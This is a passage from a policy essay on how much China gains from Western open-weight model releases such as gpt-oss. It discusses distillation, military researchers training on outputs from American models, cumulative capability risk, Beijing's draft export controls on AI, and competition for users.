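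The committees found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative with the price and performance that companies wanted. China has had many such models since at least 2025. Airbnb's choice is good evidence that businesses will use a political rival's model when domestic ones don't meet their needs, but Chinese companies have far less need to do so.

### Borrowing that leaves no derivative

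Low use of a Western model in China would show that few people there are building on it directly. A scientist who only wants a tool and trains no models gains almost nothing from a model they never use, so the paper counts are quite good evidence that gpt-oss had added little to Chinese academic research by the middle of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about companies that train their own models.

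Thinking Machines is a useful test case because it disclosed what it borrowed. It trained Inkling from scratch, so the model isn't a derivative of another model. But before the main stage of reinforcement learning, the company fine-tuned Inkling on text generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It also says that Inkling's arrangement of experts "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". In the formula's terms, it gained from the outputs of one Chinese company, Moonshot, and the design of another, DeepSeek.

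A count of derivatives would miss both. Inkling beat Kimi K2.5 on 15 of the 18 capability tests for which Thinking Machines reports both models' scores, so a benchmark table would not show that Kimi had helped train Inkling. The company says this early stage used only a small part of the computing power and that reinforcement learning used most of it. Kimi's text may have saved the company some time at the start, but it can't account for much of the final result.

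Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives a legal reason to choose an open model as a teacher. American developers may train on the outputs of Chinese open models but not on those of GPT or Claude. Sequoia is an investor with an interest in cheaper models for start-ups, but its point about permission is sound. A Chinese start-up training its first model could use gpt-oss in the same way, though Qwen would probably be a better teacher.

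Ordinary business use can be just as hard to see. Airbnb's customized models run on private servers, and models that a company doesn't upload to Hugging Face aren't included in the count of derivatives. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one, so there may be no sales records either. Outsiders know the details because Chesky mentioned Qwen in public and Congress then demanded documents. Nobody has made similar details public for Chinese companies that might be using gpt-oss.

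Chinese military researchers have used American models in ways that don't appear in tenders. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that researchers linked to the military had trained local models on the outputs of American ones. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a system that monitors social media.

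In a 2025 paper, members of a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wrote that third-party models were unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it inside military networks. By the time the paper came out, GPT-3.5 was more than two years old and much weaker than several free Chinese models. Researchers don't always use the best model available to them, so comparing a Western release only with the top-ranked Chinese model can understate what they would gain from it. The unit could have done the whole job on its own machines with either an open-weight American model or China's Qwen.

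## Repeated releases, Chinese closures and competition for users

The comparisons so far assume that Chinese companies would build and publish the same models whatever Western companies did. That assumption is reasonable for one release over a few weeks, but much less so over a year or two. A Western release could prompt Chinese companies to publish more, or it could take customers away from them. Beijing could also stop them from publishing.

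### Small steps that add up

OpenAI set two conditions for publishing gpt-oss. The model had to stay below the "high" risk threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, and it could not substantially increase the biological abilities of open models. Mowshowitz thought this was the right rule, provided that OpenAI would have held back a model that failed. But the second condition gets easier to meet every time somebody publishes a better open model. As he described it, OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model, then released it because it wasn't too far ahead of what people could already download. Another developer could now compare its own model with gpt-oss and do the same.

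Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave a similar warning. They judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small but wanted developers to weigh absolute risk too, because a series of releases could bring open models to "high or critical levels" without any obvious jump. They thought even small open models might reach the "high" threshold if AI kept improving at the same pace.

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on some dangerous skill, and a model becomes seriously dangerous at 80. American and Chinese developers take turns publishing every three months, and each new model scores 3 points more than the last. The last two columns show where open models would stand if the Americans published nothing.

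| Month | Publisher | Best open model | No American releases, Chinese companies publish anyway | No American releases, Chinese companies publish only in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | American | 63 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | Chinese | 66 | 66 | 60 |
| 6 | American | 69 | 66 | 60 |
| 9 | Chinese | 72 | 72 | 60 |
| 12 | American | 75 | 72 | 60 |
| 15 | Chinese | 78 | 78 | 60 |
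| 18 | American | 81 | 78 | 60 |
| 21 | Chinese | 84 | 84 | 60 |

Open models pass 80 points in month 18, after seven releases that each added 3 points. A reviewer who judged each release only by the points it added could have approved all seven.

How much the American releases contributed depends on what Chinese companies would have done without them. If those companies publish only in response, the American releases account for the whole rise from 60 to 81. If they would publish anyway, the American releases bring forward the date when open models reach the dangerous level from month 21 to month 18.

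An absolute limit at 80 would stop the American release in month 18 but not the Chinese one in month 21. After that, an American developer could again point out that its own model added little. Mowshowitz accepts some of this reasoning. He thinks that once somebody else has made the situation dangerous, matching them doesn't make it much worse.

### Whether Chinese companies would publish anyway

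Mowshowitz also gave the main reply to his own worry. If Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are going to publish whatever they like, a slightly better model from OpenAI doesn't set off a chain of further releases. A stricter rule, that no new open model could be better than the existing ones, would work only if other developers followed it too.

Events since then mostly support this reply. In Lambert's timeline of leading open models, gpt-oss is the only Western entry between July 2024 and the autumn of 2026. Chinese companies made all the other advances, usually by overtaking one another. Amazon's recent release of Ergo didn't raise the general level of open models much, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead on most public tests.

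One company's release can persuade another to publish its models, as Mowshowitz feared, but in the clearest case the first release was Chinese. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said that DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds, according to Cheung and Wang. They saw that publishing a model could make them famous and bring customers to their paid service. Li added that Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's service unless the company was open. Baidu had also kept its models closed but now publishes the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI.

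In the Zhipu case, it is also easy to confuse publishing a model with building a better one. When a company publishes a model it has already built, outsiders get a better baseline, but the company's own abilities stay the same. Escalation of this kind could greatly increase the risk of misuse without speeding up work at Chinese laboratories. A Western release would speed up that work only if it led those laboratories to build better models or build them sooner.

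### What a Chinese closure would change

Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models. Suppose Chinese open models stay at a score of 70, while unpublished ones start at 70 and improve by two points a month. Ten months later, an American company publishes a model that scores 80. The Chinese companies already have models at 90, so the American one gives them no new ability. But a Chinese user who can run only published weights gains 10 points. If the Chinese companies had kept publishing their best models, that user would already have had one at 90 and gained nothing from the American release.

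Most Chinese users could still use the newer models through an online service, so they would not be stuck at 70. Users who need to modify a model or keep their data on their own machines would lose most. The military has to keep its data on its own machines, but it would probably get special treatment. Cheung and Wang write that Beijing values open weights partly because government, financial and military users can run them offline on classified data. If Beijing banned only exports, a Chinese company could still give its weights privately to an army institute or a state bank, but a provincial university might not get them.

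A closure would also affect the Chinese laboratories. Moonshot can now download DeepSeek's latest model, study its design and train on its full reasoning traces. If every Chinese company kept its weights and traces private, each laboratory would have to rely much more on its own work. All of them could then use a Western open model as a source of designs and training text, even if they had no other use for it.

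Foreign users would be affected more than Chinese users, since export rules target foreign users. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty concern language models, and 40 of those disclose how they build them. Of these, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. If China closed its models, governments that had been building on them would need another supplier, and a Western release that would have attracted little interest before might then attract much more.

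### Beijing has not decided

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued in August that the Chinese government had not decided whether to keep allowing open-weight releases. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for China to "encourage open source and openness" but also for security and control, though some observers took the speech as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster points out that Beijing has the power to stop releases, so officials must have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

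Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds. The largest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organise a protest would still have to reach people through closely monitored Chinese platforms. He thinks a crackdown over cyberattacks on Chinese interests is entirely possible. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so that risk has grown.

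An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that there was little reason to worry, because few people have enough computing power to use the largest Chinese models on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This is the argument about gpt-oss with the countries swapped, and both versions leave out that developers with access to stronger models can still benefit from weaker open ones. Thinking Machines had access to stronger American models when it built Inkling, but it still borrowed from DeepSeek's design and trained on Kimi's outputs.

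Some Chinese officials and scholars do want restrictions. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, or even barring their public release. In May, at a Supreme People's Court roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a version of the tiered system that Cheung and Wang describe, with export controls on frontier models as well as security reviews.

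On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

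CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treated the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open models, but the draft's exemptions make it look less drastic. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not cover technology that is already public or foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft therefore seems to add a check on releases rather than ban them, although officials could become stricter once companies are used to reporting their releases.

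Chinese companies have kept releasing open models since then. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became public around the same time. TechNode reported the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and Beijing does not appear to have issued final rules.

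If the rules made Chinese developers remove hacking skills from their models before publishing, a Western open model might still offer Chinese hackers something new, though it would be redundant for everyone else. That doesn't seem to have happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still attacks networks well despite the cut in hacking data that Constantin reported.

### Companies that close for commercial reasons

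Companies may keep their weights private even if Beijing lets them publish. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has sold Qwen 3 Max only through its online service. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish everything while managers cared more about income from the service.

The cost of training is probably the strongest commercial reason to stop releasing weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk, which found that some Chinese laboratories were withholding their newest weights. ChinaTalk concluded that they wouldn't be able to afford to give away such expensive models. The Strategist itself expects a mix of open and closed releases.

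Moonshot has partly restricted Kimi K3. Anyone can download the model, but businesses and other large-scale users need a commercial licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). This has little effect on a university group that wants to study the model. But a Chinese company with millions of customers might have to pay for Kimi K3, so an equally good American model under a permissive licence could save the company money.

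Alibaba's plans are also evidence against a general retreat from open releases. In July the company said it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency and presents open models as a gift to poorer countries, but it will be easy to check whether Alibaba publishes the weights.

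The shortage of chips encourages Chinese companies to publish their weights. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve everybody itself, it would have less reason to publish them. Looser American chip controls might therefore lead some Chinese companies to close their models, which would make Western open models more valuable to Chinese users who need weights.

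### Taking users or speeding up rivals

A Western release could also change how good Chinese models become. Let B be the capability China would have at some later date without the release, and B′ the capability of its own models at that date once its companies have reacted. The value of the release in capability is then

V = max(W, B′) − B

Suppose B would have been 80 and the released model scores 75. V is −2 if the release takes so many customers from Chinese companies that they reach only 78, and +2 if it pushes them to work harder and they reach 82. If they don't react, B′ equals B and the formula is the same as before.

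The released model also limits China's loss. If Chinese models fell to 70, Chinese users could switch to the American one at 75, so the loss would be 5 points instead of 10. This protection weakens over time because the published weights don't improve. Once Chinese models would otherwise have reached 90, China could lose up to 15 points even with the American model available.

People who download a model for free don't pay its developer, but Webster lists several other benefits that Chinese companies get from popular open models, including attention from investors, help with recruiting and possibly more customers for Chinese cloud services. Cheung and Wang add that developers around the world improve the models, which helps make up for China's shortage of computing power, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the models. A Western model that drew away enough users would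 reduce all of these benefits.

But Moonshot was turning customers away in July. A company in that position loses little income if some customers choose an American model. It might lose more in reputation, or in the free improvements outsiders make to its models, but nobody seems to have measured either.

Download figures give a rough upper limit on how many users gpt-oss took from Chinese models. The two gpt-oss models had about 106 million downloads in total by May 2026. Even if every one had replaced a download of a Chinese model, the loss would equal only about 9% of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads that Lambert and Brand had counted by March. The real figure must be much lower, because without gpt-oss some people would have used Llama or a closed model. Over roughly the same period, China's lead over the United States in downloads kept growing. Gpt-oss was popular for its size, but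 there's no sign that it slowed the spread of Chinese models much.

Later American releases may have struggled to attract users because they weren't good enough. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) reports that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lag Chinese ones on tests of coding, agentic work and general intelligence. A company choosing purely on quality would have little reason to switch to the American models.

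It's also unclear how long a developer can keep the users it wins. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, compares open weights to the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied to developing countries. Ethiopia became so dependent on its supplier that it regained some bargaining power only after years, and with the help of a rival Chinese supplier. But a model is usually much easier to replace than a telephone network, and many developers left Llama within about eighteen months, evidently without great difficulty. The comparison fits better when a government also adopts the technology around the model, such as Chinese cloud services.

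The evidence that gpt-oss pushed Chinese laboratories to work faster is even weaker. OpenAI released GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, within days of gpt-oss. If Chinese companies hurried that autumn, they could have been responding to GPT-5 or to each other. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies tried to build their own versions of Anthropic's closed Mythos model because of its abilities. Closed Western models can therefore also spur Chinese developers, and an open release may add little pressure.

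### The dispute over whether to publish

Supporters of Western releases care a great deal about this competition. Lambert's ATOM Project campaigns for more American investment in open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that technology companies signed and sent to Washington in July, argues more broadly that open models increase competition, lower costs and let customers avoid depending on one provider. In the version Microsoft (2026) published in August, the test of American leadership is whether the country builds an open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy, not whether it has the single best model. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft sells cloud services, so both would profit if more businesses ran their own models.

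The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them after release, though neither point shows that China gains much. But the claim that an American model would win users around the world is in some tension with the claim that it would be useless in China. If the model were good enough for a bank in Jakarta to switch from Qwen, a bank in Shenzhen might switch too.

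Both claims can be true if users outside China have their own reasons to prefer an American model. American companies that use Qwen now risk a congressional investigation like the one Airbnb faced, and Li Zixuan's remark suggests that many Americans already distrust Chinese services. An American model that only matched Qwen might therefore win many customers in the United States without giving Chinese users any new ability. A much better model would win more customers but also give China more. The case for publishing is strongest for a model that is about as good as the Chinese ones, runs on the same hardware and contains no new methods worth copying. gpt-oss came fairly close to meeting these conditions, apart from its efficiency and the design ideas that Xiaomi and DeepSeek adopted.

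Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had made "a huge mistake" by releasing gpt-oss, as had everyone who urged it to do so for the sake of an American technology stack. He advised anyone who wants to stop a rival from catching up not to "make it easy to follow". Even leaving misuse aside, he thought the release was a mistake, mainly because he expected Chinese companies to train on gpt-oss's outputs and work out OpenAI's methods.

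US officials had a similar worry before gpt-oss was released. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its 2024 report on open-weight models, warned that foreign developers could learn about architecture and training techniques from open models. It noted that leading laboratories had already used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models of similar ability. NTIA thought this could speed up international competition in military AI and undermine American controls on chips.

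Events after the release of gpt-oss give Mowshowitz some support. Chinese companies copied parts of its design, and Alibaba Cloud's researchers used it as a teacher model. But the known cases are too small to account for much of China's progress, and the large distillation campaigns targeted Claude. The supporters' evidence is no better, since they can point to millions of downloads but not to any Chinese company that fell behind because of them.

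Developers could also ignore competition and decide how openly to release each model based on how dangerous it is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness, chosen on the basis of a rigorous risk assessment and evidence of safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Chen Bing's proposal in China has a similar structure but is concerned only with China's security.

Such a rule would stop the small steps from adding up only if developers in both countries followed it. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. They are still far from agreeing to limit the publication of weights. Until they do, if an American company withholds a dangerous model, a Chinese company may publish an equally dangerous one a few months later and gain the users as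 well.
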